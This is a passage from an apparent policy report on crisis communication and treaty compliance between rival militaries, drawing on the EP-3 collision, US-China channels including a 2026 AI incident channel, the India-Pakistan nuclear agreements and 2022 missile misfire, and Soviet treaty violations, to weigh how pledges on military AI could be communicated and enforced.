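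The American military gave its account sooner and in public. About 18 hours after the collision, Admiral Dennis Blair, head of US Pacific Command in Hawaii, said the Chinese fighter had bumped the wing of the larger, slower American plane (Scoop, *US Navy Admiral Describes Aircraft Incident*, 2001). Publicly blaming the Chinese pilot would have made it hard for a PLA officer to admit a mistake in private.

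The two governments made no visible use of the 1998 agreement while China held the crew. Officials later discussed the collision under the agreement, at a special meeting in Guam in September and again in Beijing in December. By then the two militaries had suspended most other contacts, partly because the American defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, had restricted them.

### Why calls go unanswered

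One explanation for Chinese silence is that officers have no authority to speak before the leadership has decided on a position. The other is that Beijing withholds contact as a political signal. If officers lack authority, they should be silent in the first hours or days after any serious incident, whether relations are good or bad, and respond once the leaders have decided. Silence meant as a political signal can last for months, and Beijing would have to say what it objected to so that the other side could understand the signal and respond.

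The 17-month break in formal US-China defence talks that followed Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in August 2022 was plainly a signal. China's foreign ministry publicly cancelled talks between theatre commanders, defence policy talks and maritime consultations. Officers had held such talks before, so the ministry was withdrawing permission they already had. Diário de Notícias' *China e EUA acordam reforçar comunicação militar para reduzir riscos de conflito* reports that Biden and Xi agreed to restore contact in November 2023, though communication remained limited. Formal defence talks resumed in January 2024.

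The balloon incident of 2023 is less clear. On 4 February an American fighter shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon off South Carolina, and the Pentagon immediately asked for a secure call between the defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, and his counterpart, Wei Fenghe. China refused. Wei may have had no instructions that day. Five days later China's defence ministry said publicly that the American use of force had not created a suitable atmosphere for talks. By then the leadership had evidently decided not to take the call.

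Lack of authority seems to explain the EP-3 case better. Chinese diplomats met the US ambassador from the start and had a demand within days, but they may not have had reliable facts from the PLA. The purges since 2023 have probably made this problem worse by giving officers more reason to wait for instructions.

The two causes need different remedies. If officers lack authority, the leaders could approve a short message in advance and name an officer who may send it without further permission. If Beijing is sending a signal, better equipment will not help, and the leaders would have to promise to keep the channel open during political disputes. Winkler thinks an agreement between the two governments would hold up better than the existing ones between defence ministries, because the central government in Beijing has repeatedly told its ministry to break off contact. Suspending contact might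 be more embarrassing under a higher-level agreement, though Xi could still order it. US defence secretaries Weinberger and Rumsfeld used the same tactic.

### The arrangements of 2026

The White House and China's foreign ministry both announced a channel for AI incidents on 26 September 2026. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy's *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (2026) reports that American officials had described plans for it before Trump and Xi met that week. Neither government has publicly said which office would answer it or whether it covers military systems. The only officials known to be connected with it are those in the AI dialogue under Bessent and He Lifeng.

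Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* argues for a separate channel, on the grounds that the leaders' hotline and the defence telephone link fall short in speed, expertise, protocols and resilience. The new channel would let American officials reach Chinese counterparts with technical knowledge if, for example, an autonomous system malfunctions or criminals steal an advanced model. However, an official who understands AI models may not know where a naval vessel is.

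The planned memorandum on crisis communication between the two militaries is just as unclear. ABC News described the Chinese foreign ministry's one-page statement, also issued on 26 September, as light on details. American statements after the summit did not mention the memorandum, according to Diário de Notícias. It was still unfinished in early December. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) attributes the slow progress to differing views within the US administration, so the delay does not seem to come from Beijing.

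The Crisis Communications and Prevention Working Group was six years old when it met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. American and Chinese officials held the first meeting of a crisis communications working group by video on 28 and 29 October 2020, according to an official release carried by Defense-Aerospace (2020). China's defence ministry counts the November session as the fourth, as Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reports. Other reports described the group as new. Diário de Notícias wrote that it grew out of the September understanding, and UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* called the November session its first meeting. The confusion probably arose because this was the group's first meeting since the September announcement.

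Governments have encouraged such confusion by announcing old channels again. In November 2025 Hegseth said that he and Dong Jun had agreed to "set up" military channels. Hürriyet Daily News' *US seeks to reboot military channels with China* pointed out that such channels had existed for years and had sometimes fallen out of use.

The 2020 working group meeting included officers from the CMC's Joint Staff Department and the PLA's Southern Theatre Command, who would know about operations. In November 2026 Cynthia Carras, the Pentagon official responsible for China, Taiwan and Mongolia, represented the United States, and Senior Colonel Wang Wei of the PLA's Office for International Military Cooperation led the Chinese delegation. Carras and Wang can negotiate procedures but do not command forces.

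The theatre commanders do command forces. Paparo, who now leads Pacific Command, met General Yang Zhibin at a conference in Victoria, Canada. Yang's Eastern Theatre Command is responsible for operations around Taiwan. It was the first meeting between leaders of the two commands in two years. HK01, a Hong Kong news site, dates the meeting to 31 August, citing a photograph released by the American command. Other reports date it to September, probably because the conference ran until 2 September and China's defence ministry discussed it on 4 September. The ministry mentioned a meeting with American representatives without naming Paparo, according to Lianhe Zaobao, a Singapore newspaper.

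The maritime consultations also continued, in Hawaii in May and in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November. In Shanghai, the PLA Navy hosted officers from Pacific Command, the Pacific Fleet, the air force and the coast guard, along with Pentagon officials. The two sides reviewed the past year's encounters under the 2014 rules and set topics for 2027.

The following table shows who would be on each end of these channels. None of them has published rules for military AI.

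| Channel | American side | Chinese side | Connection with military AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Leaders' hotline** | The White House | Xi's staff | Leaders could raise any incident |
| **Defence telephone link, 2008** | The defence secretary's office | The defence ministry | Officials could discuss an incident, if they had the facts |
| **Maritime consultations, 1998, and encounter rules, 2014** | Pacific Command and naval officers | PLA Navy officers | Officers could review how an autonomous naval vessel behaved, usually months later |
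| **Theatre commanders' contacts** | Paparo | Yang | No public sign that they discussed it |
| **Crisis communication working group** | Pentagon policy officials | The PLA's international cooperation office | Plans procedures and does not answer emergency calls |
| **Crisis memorandum, unsigned** | Not announced | Not announced | Unknown |
| **AI incident channel** | Not announced; the Treasury leads the AI dialogue | Not announced; He Lifeng leads the AI dialogue | Unclear |

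### A collision with an autonomous vessel

Suppose an American autonomous patrol vessel hits a Chinese frigate in the South China Sea one July night, injuring three sailors. It is 2 a.m. in Beijing and 2 p.m. the previous day in Washington. The frigate's captain learns of the collision immediately and radios the vessel, but it has no crew to answer. The 1972 agreement and the signalling code both assumed that each ship had a commander who could explain his intentions.

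The Americans monitoring the vessel from a distant control room see an alarm or lose contact. They report to the Pacific Fleet, which informs Pacific Command and the Pentagon, perhaps within half an hour. Everyone in this chain may know that nobody ordered the collision, but none of them knows why it happened. The software may have misread the frigate's lights, or someone may have jammed the navigation signal or hacked the controls. The records that would show the cause may be on the damaged vessel, which the Chinese navy could tow away. The two governments would then argue over whether China could inspect the vessel, as they did over the EP-3 in 2001.

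Several Americans could speak to China. The crew of another American ship nearby could offer help by radio, Paparo could try to reach the Chinese theatre commander, and Hegseth could ask for Dong Jun on the defence telephone link. Most of the American delay would come from deciding what to say, because lawyers and intelligence officials would not want to admit a fault before engineers had found one. Anything that sounded like an apology would probably go to the president for approval.

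The Chinese captain reports to the Southern Theatre Command, which reports to the CMC's Joint Operations Command Center. He can accept help for his injured sailors but not an explanation on China's behalf. Staff officers must decide whether to wake Xi and what to tell him. Only one general is left on the CMC, so few people can settle the matter without Xi. If Hegseth calls during these hours, Dong may know less about the collision than Hegseth does. China's foreign ministry could first hear of it from the American embassy.

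If someone in Washington also uses the AI incident channel, a Chinese trade or technology official might receive an account that the PLA has not seen. Any difference between that account and Hegseth's would look suspicious in Beijing, even if haste was the only cause.

In the reverse case, a Chinese autonomous vessel hits an American destroyer. The destroyer's captain reports to his fleet, and the Pentagon learns of the collision quickly. The PLA officers who monitor the Chinese vessel have the information Washington needs, but they may be afraid to report that equipment their superiors approved has failed. If a civilian agency operates the vessel, the PLA could truthfully deny that it was a navy ship, and the maritime agreements might not apply.

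American officials would probably want to release video of the collision, as the navy did after Chinese ships harassed its vessels in 2009. Releasing it would put pressure on Beijing but make a private admission less likely. If Chinese officials said two days later that a software fault had caused the collision, many Americans would take that for an excuse, even if it was true.

The leaders could shorten the delay by approving a first message before any accident. In it, the navy that owns the vessel would state that the vessel was involved in a collision, that no commander ordered the collision, and that similar vessels nearby have been told to stop. The other navy could check the last statement by radar within minutes. A theatre commander could send this message while engineers looked for the cause, but only if Xi and the American president had agreed beforehand that the commander could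 do so without asking them.

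## India and Pakistan: agreements between a civilian-led and an army-led command

Elected politicians head India's nuclear command, while the army dominates Pakistan's, so the two countries' record helps to show which agreements can work between forces under very different command. The two governments have exchanged lists of their nuclear facilities every January since 1992, even after armed conflict. But when India accidentally fired a missile into Pakistan on 9 March 2022, it did not admit the mistake for two days, although the two armies had a hotline.

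### The two nuclear commands

In India, only the Political Council, which the prime minister chairs, can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. The national security adviser heads an Executive Council that advises the Political Council and carries out its orders. The Strategic Forces Command, a military headquarters, manages the weapons. The cabinet published this outline in January 2003. Scientific American points out that little is known about how the system works in detail, because India makes its nuclear policy in secret.

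Pakistan's prime minister chairs a similar body, the National Command Authority, on which ministers sit with military chiefs. Army generals have always run its secretariat, the Strategic Plans Division, which manages the nuclear stockpile and does the planning. Military officers also tend to speak for the authority in public. During a crisis with India in 2019, the armed forces' spokesman told reporters, "I hope you know what the NCA means", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Flying Under The Radar* (2022). In May 2025 the military announced that the prime minister had called a meeting of the authority, but the defence minister then said none was scheduled.

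Pakistan's 27th constitutional amendment, passed in November 2025, gave the army chief more formal power over nuclear weapons. It also made the army chief, Field Marshal Asim Munir, chief of defence forces, ranking above the heads of the navy and air force. Chatham House's *Pakistan’s 27th constitutional amendment moves it one step closer to authoritarian rule* (2025) reports that he has full command of the Strategic Plans Division in this role. The amendment abolished the post of chairman of the joint chiefs, which had in principle been open to admirals and air marshals. It also created a Commander of the National Strategic Command, who must come from the army. *Pakistan Army*, a report by the European Union's asylum agency (EUAA), states that this commander oversees the nuclear command and reports through the army's chain. In the view of Himal Southasian, a regional magazine, the amendment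 formalised what had been unofficial practice.

Accounts differ on how much authority the prime minister keeps. The Week's *There is now only one power czar in Pakistan* (2025), an Indian report, suggests that the army chief has taken over the National Command Authority's former role. That may overstate the change, since controlling the secretariat is different from having the legal right to order a launch. The Express Tribune, a Pakistani newspaper, wrote that the reform gives the prime minister a larger part in appointments. But it also reported that, under the accompanying legislation, the prime minister reappoints the nuclear commander on the army chief's recommendation, and nobody can challenge the appointment in court. The prime minister would have to rely on people who now answer to Munir to carry out any promise he made to India about nuclear software.

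The two commands also differ in when they give field commanders the ability to use nuclear weapons. *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability* (Arceneaux, 2023) distinguishes three arrangements. Under *delegative control*, commanders can physically use the weapons even in peacetime. Under *conditional control*, they gain that ability early in a crisis, and under *assertive control*, only late in one. Analysts have usually placed India near assertive control and Pakistan near conditional control. India may be moving away from assertive control, because it increasingly stores missiles in sealed tubes where warheads can stay attached permanently. Former Indian officials have reportedly said that part of the force could launch within seconds or minutes. If so, either country would have less time to explain an accident.

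### Three agreements and the offices that run them

On 31 December 1988, the foreign secretaries of India and Pakistan, their senior career diplomats, signed a ban on attacking each other's nuclear facilities. Pakistan had feared such an attack by India. According to NTI's *India-Pakistan Non-Attack Agreement* (1988), the ban covers "any action aimed at causing the destruction of, or damage to" a reactor, an enrichment or reprocessing plant, or a large store of radioactive material. Each country must also give the other the sites' latitude and longitude every 1 January, and whenever they change.

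Diplomats carry out the annual exchange of lists of nuclear installations. *Annual exchange of lists of nuclear installations and facilities* (2026), from Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, reports that on 1 January 2026 the ministry in Islamabad gave Pakistan's list to a representative of the Indian High Commission. India's foreign ministry gave its list to a Pakistani representative in New Delhi at the same time. News On AIR's *India, Pakistan exchange list of nuclear installations under agreement* (2026) noted that it was the 35th exchange in a row. It took place less than eight months after the two countries fought each other and about seven weeks after Pakistan reorganized its nuclear command.

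The Stimson Center's *Nuclear Risk Reduction Between India and Pakistan* (2024) cites research finding that the two countries' lists of nuclear facilities seldom change and that they omit some facilities, including new ones. Neither country inspects the other's sites to check the lists. The agreement also does not specify whether its ban on attacks covers cyberattacks. India has proposed extending the ban to civilian and economic targets, but Pakistan has refused, according to NTI's *India-Pakistan Non-Attack Agreement*.

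The 2005 *Agreement on Pre-Notification of Flight Testing of Ballistic Missiles*, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs, also relies on diplomats. Each foreign ministry must notify the other, through the high commissions, at least three days before a five-day period in which a test may take place. Other national authorities warn pilots and ships. The launch site must be at least 40 kilometres from the border or the Line of Control, the ceasefire line in Kashmir, and the planned impact area must be at least 75 kilometres away.

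To give notice, the sender fills in the test dates on a very short official form and confirms that the test obeys the distance rules, without naming the missile or the place. A diplomat could send the form knowing as little about the missile as the Soviet ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin knew about the Backfire bomber.

India and Pakistan usually notify each other of missile tests, but Stimson found that India tested a submarine-launched missile in 2016 without telling Pakistan, and that both countries have failed to announce some tests of short-range missiles. The agreement covers "land or sea launched, surface-to-surface" missiles, so India might argue that it doesn't apply to a missile fired from underwater.

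Notification has made tests somewhat more predictable, but it has not stopped governments from using them as threats. Pakistan fired three types of missile in quick succession during the 2001–2002 standoff. Neither country held such tests after the 2008 Mumbai attacks or during the 2019 crisis, and Stimson cautiously attributes a small part of this restraint to the agreement. But on 3 May 2025, four days before fighting began, Pakistan's military announced a launch of its Abdali ballistic missile.

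The 2007 *Agreement on Reducing the Risk from Accidents Relating to Nuclear Weapons* (text from India's Ministry of External Affairs) requires each country to tell the other "immediately" of an accident that could spread radioactive fallout across the border or create a risk of nuclear war. Either country can use the hotline between the foreign secretaries or the military hotline between the directors general of military operations (DGMOs), who run each army's operations. Each country maintains its own safeguards "as it deems necessary", so neither had to change its command system to sign.

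No known accident has required a notice under the 2007 agreement, and it may no longer be in force. It lasts five years at a time and continues only if both governments agree. In *India responds positively to Pakistan's proposal for extension in the bilateral Agreement* (2017), Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs announced an extension to 2022. Neither government seems to have announced another. The agreement on missile tests, by contrast, renews automatically unless one side objects, according to the copy in the Stimson Center's *Agreement On Pre-Notification Of Flight Testing Of Ballistic Missiles* (2012).

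The table sets out who must tell whom. It includes a 1991 agreement on military aircraft, which became important after the accident of 2022.

| Agreement | What one side tells the other | Who sends and receives it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear facilities, 1988** | Coordinates of nuclear sites | Each foreign ministry hands its list to the other country's high commission | Every 1 January, and after any change |
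| **Airspace, 1991** | Results of an inquiry into an accidental violation | Diplomats pass them to the other air force's headquarters | "Without delay" |
| **Missile tests, 2005** | Dates of a ballistic missile test | The foreign ministries, through the high commissions | At least three days before the launch period |
| **Nuclear accidents, 2007** | News of an accident that could affect the other country | The foreign secretaries or the DGMOs, by hotline, or another agreed channel | Immediately |

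### The military hotline and the ceasefire of May 2025

The hotline between the two countries' directors general of military operations (DGMOs) is older than the one between their foreign secretaries. In August 2005 the two governments agreed to upgrade the DGMOs' hotline and set up the foreign secretaries' hotline, according to Rediff's *Indo-Pak to notify before missile tests* (2005). As far as Stimson could establish in 2024, the foreign secretaries had never used theirs in a crisis.

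The military hotline helped to end the fighting of May 2025. After gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir, India struck sites in Pakistan on 7 May. India's director general of military operations (DGMO), Lieutenant General Rajiv Ghai, later said that his Pakistani counterpart had rebuffed his attempt to explain the strikes and warned of a severe response. On 10 May the Pakistani DGMO, Major General Kashif Abdullah, called Ghai at 3.35 p.m. Indian time. India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, announced that evening that the two had agreed to stop all firing and military action on land, at sea and in the air from 5 p.m.

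The same two directors general of military operations (DGMOs) achieved nothing with the hotline at the start of the fighting but arranged a ceasefire in 85 minutes at the end, probably because their leaders had become more willing to stop. Donald Trump announced the ceasefire before either government did, and India and Pakistan still disagree about how much American mediation contributed. The hotline helped because each DGMO could turn a political decision into orders, which a foreign secretary cannot do.

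### The missile of March 2022

Pakistani radar detected the missile over India at 6.43 p.m. Pakistani time on 9 March 2022. It crossed the border three minutes later and crashed near Mian Channu at 6.50, damaging property but hurting nobody. Pakistan judged that it carried no warhead. The Federation of American Scientists identified it as very probably a BrahMos, a supersonic cruise missile that India developed with Russia. India apparently had no means of destroying it in flight.

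Pakistani officials said that India did not use its military hotlines to warn them about the missile. Pakistan's military told the press about it on 10 March. India's defence ministry confirmed the launch on 11 March in a three-paragraph statement that blamed a technical malfunction during maintenance, according to DW's *India reports 'accidental firing' of missile into Pakistan* (2022). Some reports claimed that India had informed Pakistan quickly, but Pakistan's national security adviser, Moeed Yusuf, denied this, according to The EurAsian Times. On 15 March India's defence minister, Rajnath Singh, told parliament that it was "later learnt" that the missile had landed in Pakistan, but he did not say how much later (Rediff, 2022).

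India's leaders probably knew of the launch long before they admitted it. Kapil Kak, a retired Indian air vice marshal, thought the head of the air force would have heard within about five minutes. APLN's *An Accidental Missile Launch and a Lesson for Indian Communications* suggests the government may have wanted to establish the facts before taking a public position. Christopher Clary, a political scientist at the University at Albany, suggests in War on the Rocks' *The Curious Case of the Accidental Indian Missile Launch* that India may have hoped Pakistan would not notice, or may have been unsure where the missile had gone. In any of these cases, India could still have made a short call to say the launch was an accident.

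The silence was dangerous because Pakistan had to guess what the launch meant. According to an Indian press report cited by the Federation of American Scientists, Pakistan's air force grounded all aircraft for nearly six hours and kept frontline bases on alert until 14 March. Other reports, mentioned by the United States Institute of Peace (USIP), claimed that Pakistan prepared a retaliatory strike but did not launch it. Pakistan may also have tracked the missile poorly, since Indian officials said it was launched about 175 kilometres from where Pakistan first detected it.

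None of the three nuclear agreements clearly covered the launch. The 2005 agreement applies to planned tests of ballistic missiles, but this was an unplanned launch of a cruise missile. India had turned down a Pakistani proposal to include cruise missiles, according to CASS, a Pakistani think tank. The 2007 agreement applies to accidents with nuclear weapons, but American intelligence lists the BrahMos as a conventional missile. Its last announced extension had also run out a few weeks before the launch.

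Clary argues that the delay appears to have broken the 1991 airspace agreement, which requires each side to investigate an accidental violation promptly and inform the other air force "without delay". This is the strongest argument that India broke a rule. However, India could answer that a missile is not an aircraft, since the closing articles refer to military aircraft in the copy held by PA-X (1991), a database of peace agreements.

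India's inquiry blamed three air force officers for departing from standard procedures, and the government dismissed them in August 2022, as Kadidal (2022) reported for the defence publisher Janes. One of them, Wing Commander Abhinav Sharma, challenged his dismissal in the Delhi High Court. In May 2023 the government told the court that the officers had been grossly negligent and that the accident had cost 240 million rupees, according to Firstpost's *Accidental firing of BrahMos missile into Pakistan cost India Rs 24 crore* (2023).

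Pakistan rejected the finding. Its Ministry of Foreign Affairs had demanded a joint investigation on 12 March in *Indian official acceptance of “Accidental Firing” of Missile* (2022), but India never agreed to one. The Wire's *Misfired BrahMos Which Landed in Pakistan Could Have Led to Warlike Situation* reports that after the dismissals, Pakistan said India was using individual error to hide faults in the whole system. India had a commercial reason to prefer human error to a technical fault, because it had just agreed to sell BrahMos missiles to the Philippines for about $375 million. But Indian defence sources said that someone would have had to bypass the safety locks and enter launch codes, which makes a purely technical fault less likely.

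Both explanations could be partly right, because a safe system should not let a few careless officers launch a missile. Shukla (2022) writes in *BrahMos can't be mistaken for nuclear-tipped missile* that India requires two people to launch a nuclear ballistic missile but not an air-launched BrahMos. India has not disclosed which version of the BrahMos it fired.

The accident led to no new agreement. The Stimson Center's *Political incentives will determine the next India-Pakistan missile agreement* argues that the accident's consequences were too minor to convince either government that one was necessary.

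### Statements on human control

India and Pakistan have both endorsed human control of nuclear weapons, but in separate statements to international bodies. In February 2026, Misri gave the Conference on Disarmament India's assurance about "decisions regarding nuclear weapons". According to the Arms Control Association, Pakistan wrote to the United Nations that it supports "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions" and wants all nuclear powers to endorse it. Pakistan also endorsed the Blueprint for Action from a 2024 summit on military AI in South Korea. The Blueprint extends human control to actions critical to "informing and executing" a decision. On paper, Pakistan has therefore accepted a duty that applies within the Strategic Plans Division, while India's wording may cover only the decisions themselves.

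India and Pakistan do not appear to have discussed AI in official talks. The last publicly known meeting of their experts on nuclear confidence-building measures was in December 2012. Either country could put AI into its warning or planning systems without having to explain to the other what it meant by human control.

### Why the routine duties have lasted

Under a 1988 agreement, India and Pakistan exchange lists of their nuclear installations each year. The Stanley Center's *Through the Sands of Time* (2024) calls it the only agreement between the two countries that they have "unfailingly implemented". This record suggests that differences in command matter little when a duty is narrow and regular, because a diplomat hands over a document on a known date, whoever controls the weapons.

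The exchange may survive because it requires so little. Neither army has to change its plans or admit inspectors, and either government can leave a site off its list. The 2022 accident supports this explanation, since India was slow to report something embarrassing. The delay is also evidence against blaming such failures on army-led command, because India's command is civilian-led.

A missile test notice is about as easy to send as a list, yet India and Pakistan have both sometimes failed to send one, so ease cannot be the whole explanation. Another reason may be that a missing list is easier for others to notice. Both governments publicly announce the exchange of lists, so a missing one would be obvious the same day. Test notices are confidential, and the country holding the test decides whether its missile is covered. With so few agreements to compare, this is only a plausible reading.

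A pledge on military AI could use the same design. On a fixed date, the two governments could exchange lists of the tasks that software performs in their nuclear commands and the officers who would answer for an accident. This exchange might well survive a political crisis, though it would prove little about how the software behaved. A prompt accident notice would be much more useful, but it has to come from people who know what happened, before their government settles on an explanation. The 2007 agreement names suitable officers, the two DGMOs, but does not authorise them to call before their leaders have decided what to say.

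## How agreements are enforced and why they lapse

India and Pakistan have kept exchanging lists of nuclear sites partly because neither would gain much by stopping. A pledge on military AI would restrict things that armed forces want to do, so it has to be enforced. The other government can respond to a breach with diplomacy or retaliation. The state that broke the pledge also has to discipline those responsible, which is hardest when its own leaders ordered the breach.

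### What one government can do about another's breach

No court can compel the United States or China to keep a promise about its armed forces. A government that suspects a breach can complain and ask for consultations. If those fail, it can suspend its own duties until the other side complies, or withdraw. International law lets a state suspend or end a treaty after a *material breach*, a violation of something essential to the treaty's purpose. A government can abandon a political commitment like the Lima statement without such a breach.

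Suspending an agreement in response to a violation works best when the agreement limits weapons. If one side builds 100 missiles over the limit, the other can build 100 more and cancel the advantage. Suspension works less well for a pledge of human control. If the PLA let a program send attack warnings to the leadership without an officer's review, the United States would gain nothing by removing its own officers and would make an accidental war more likely. Washington would have to retaliate in some other area, for example by stopping an exchange of data. But a faulty warning program endangers the country that uses it, so each side has some reason to keep the pledge even if the other breaks it.

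### The Krasnoyarsk radar

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited Soviet and American defences against long-range missiles. A large radar deep inside a country might help guide interceptors, so the treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of each country's territory, facing outward. Radars for tracking objects in space could be built anywhere.

*History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (Podvig, 2002) reports that in September 1979 the Soviet government approved a set of new early-warning radars, including one near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The Krasnoyarsk radar would close a gap in coverage to the northeast. A lawful site such as Norilsk, in the far north, had harsh weather and no infrastructure. Savel'yev and Detinov, quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Krasnoyarsk* (2019), write that the defence minister, Dmitri Ustinov, and the General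 Staff settled a long internal debate in favour of the cheaper inland site. Moscow would say that the radar was for tracking objects in space. This was partly true, but the radar was the same type as the early-warning radars elsewhere.

American analysts found the Abalakovo radar on satellite photographs in July 1983. The National Photographic Interpretation Center's *Abalakovo Phased-Array Radar Facility, USSR* (1984) estimated that construction had begun two to two and a half years before the discovery. The site was about 760 kilometres from the nearest border. The analysts judged the radar's purpose partly from its antennas, which tilted at 20 degrees, like those of other Soviet early-warning radars. Antennas on the radars that managed Moscow's missile defences tilted at 25 degrees.

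That autumn the Americans took the matter to the Standing Consultative Commission (SCC), which the treaty had created to handle questions of compliance. The American commissioner, General Richard Ellis, asked the Soviet Union to stop building until the two sides had settled the dispute. His counterpart, Viktor Starodubov, called the charge "groundless". Gertz (1985), in *Siberian radar facility called most serious ABM violation*, took this exchange from a leaked secret report. Ellis answered that the radar pointed the wrong way to follow Soviet spacecraft as they entered orbit or landed.

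It is harder to establish when Soviet diplomats learned the truth. In October 1989 the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the Soviet parliament that the radar violated the treaty, and that the leadership had needed time to learn "the whole truth". In *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989), the Los Angeles Times took him to mean that the military had misled civilian leaders. But the party's own staff had known since at least December 1986, when Katayev (1986), an official in the Central Committee's defence department, wrote in a note that the radar contradicted the treaty because its antenna faced inland.

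Hoffman (2010), in *The Glasnost tours*, calls Shevardnadze's claim dubious because Shevardnadze had signed a memo about the radar in November 1987 with the other members of the Big Five, the Soviet arms control commission. The memo, in the National Security Archive's *Considerations on issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty*, puts "violations" in quotation marks and contains no admission of one. It therefore doesn't prove that Shevardnadze knew the whole story, but it shows that he was bargaining. As a last resort, the signers would dismantle the radar's equipment if the United States and the Soviet Union both promised not to leave the ABM Treaty for ten years.

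### What the Standing Consultative Commission could do

The SCC met in private every spring and autumn, and whenever else the commissioners agreed. Bunn (1990), in *The ABM Treaty and National Security*, credits it with settling several disputes. When the Americans suspected the Soviets of building forbidden missile silos, the Soviets explained that they were building command centres and eventually laid out the parts for American satellites to see. The Americans also asked about air-defence radar activity at a missile test range, and the Soviets soon stopped it.

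The commission could not issue a ruling or order anyone to stop building. It worked when a government was willing to explain or change something. The admirals who reviewed incidents at sea also met privately, but they could punish a pilot when they returned home, whereas Starodubov could not move a radar that his defence minister had put in the wrong place.

Caspar Weinberger, the American defence secretary, complained in 1985 that the commission had failed to resolve any significant question. Bunn thinks the commission's earlier record shows that Weinberger was wrong. But Weinberger had a point about Soviet evasion, since the 1987 Soviet memo advised keeping Washington's other accusations off the agenda of the coming summit and sending them to the commission.

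The Soviet Union also objected to the United States replacing old early-warning radars at Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales in Britain with new ones of a type the treaty restricted. The United States called this modernisation. In October 1985 the Soviet Union offered to stop work at Krasnoyarsk if the United States gave up both projects, but the United States refused. In 1987 John Rhinelander, the legal adviser to the American team that negotiated the treaty, was asked to rate both projects on a scale where 100 was the clearest possible violation. He gave Thule about 60 and Fylingdales about 70.

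Political pressure eventually worked where the commission had failed. In September 1987 a Soviet physicist, Yevgeny Velikhov, got permission to show the radar to members of Congress, who found a shoddy, unfinished building with ordinary windows. Mikhail Gorbachev halted construction the next month. In 1988 the United States declared that new nuclear agreements would be "impossible" while the radar stood, and threatened to call it a material breach, as the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says* reported. This position put at risk a treaty on strategic weapons that Gorbachev wanted.

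The two governments then argued about how much of the radar to destroy. According to State Department notes of talks that September, the Soviet side offered to remove the face of the transmitter antenna and keep the building for space research. The Americans wanted both the transmitter and receiver structures destroyed, because the Soviet Union could otherwise finish the radar quickly if it ever left the treaty. A year later the Soviet Union agreed to dismantle everything without conditions. An AI pledge would have no equivalent remedy, because software is easy to reinstall.

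The Soviet Union gained little from the violation. Podvig points out that the only American missiles able to exploit the gap were on submarines in the Pacific and were poorly suited to a disarming first strike. The CIA had privately concluded by June 1986 that the radar was for early warning and that the Soviet Union had chosen the site to save money. Bunn argues that if Washington had abandoned the treaty in response, as some officials wanted, Moscow would have had no reason to take the radar down.

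### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet Union also signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons entirely. But from the mid-1970s it built Biopreparat, a large weapons research organisation disguised as a civilian one. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) publishes internal papers that show who protected the programme, but not who first ordered it. An organisation of that size could hardly have existed without approval from the party's leaders.

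In 1979 anthrax killed at least 68 people in Sverdlovsk, downwind of a military laboratory. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. The Biological Weapons Convention let other states complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there. American officials considered other routes. The CIA's *SCC-XXIX Decision Document* lists "BWC", apparently the convention, among the subjects they might raise at the Standing Consultative Commission (SCC) in October 1985.

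Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's institutes, provided much better evidence when he fled to Britain in October 1989 and described the whole system. On 5 January 1990 the Soviet foreign ministry cautiously proposed telling the West that the Sverdlovsk accident was under investigation, and exchanging some information. Five days later the defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, objected that this would contradict everything Moscow had said. The next day Viktor Karpov, a deputy foreign minister, withdrew the wording. Two Central Committee officials added that Karpov had "no right to disclose" such information.

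The British and American ambassadors protested in May 1990. Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member responsible for military industry, then sent Gorbachev a letter giving a selective account of the programme. Hoffman concludes that Soviet officials lied to the world and to each other, including to their president. It is unclear how much Gorbachev knew before the letter. Shevardnadze was by then part of the deception. On 1 August he told the American secretary of state, James Baker, "We have no biological weapons", reading from talking points that officials had drafted in Zaikov's office.

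Western experts visited some of the sites in January 1991 and left more suspicious than before. Boris Yeltsin ordered the programme closed in April 1992 and put a general who used to run the Soviet chemical weapons programme in charge of the shutdown. Newsweek's *Planning a Plague* reported a second defector's testimony that offensive work had continued after the order.

| | Krasnoyarsk radar | Biological weapons |
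|---|---|---|
| **Who ordered it** | Ustinov and the General Staff chose the site; the government approved the plan | Probably the party leadership; the defence ministry protected the secret |
| **What the diplomats knew** | They denied the violation from 1983; their minister was bargaining over the radar by 1987 | Senior diplomats were helping to conceal it by 1990 |
| **How others found out** | Satellite photographs | An outbreak of disease, then a defector |
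| **How long correction took** | Six years from discovery to a promise to dismantle it | Thirteen years from the outbreak to Yeltsin's order |

A forbidden AI program would resemble the laboratories more than the radar, because it could share a building and a purpose with permitted work. The foreign ministry's retreat also shows the risk of relying on diplomats to correct a breach. Its diplomats knew enough to want a change, but the defence ministry stopped them within a week.

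### Discipline inside each chain of command

Nobody disobeyed orders at Krasnoyarsk, so military discipline could not have prevented the violation. Shevardnadze told parliament in 1989 that the leadership should have asked who had made the decision, but Ustinov had died almost five years earlier. Domestic enforcement is more useful when a unit breaks a promise its leaders made.

An American officer who disobeys a lawful order or regulation can face a court-martial, so a summit pledge becomes enforceable only after the Pentagon has written it into an order or regulation. Senior officials can also lose their jobs. In August 2007 a bomber crew unknowingly flew six nuclear-armed cruise missiles from North Dakota to Louisiana, and nobody noticed they were missing for about 36 hours. After this and a second lapse, the defence secretary, Robert Gates, removed the civilian and military heads of the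 air force. Lapses involving AI may be harder to detect, because a crew's habits with software are harder to check than the number of nuclear warheads.

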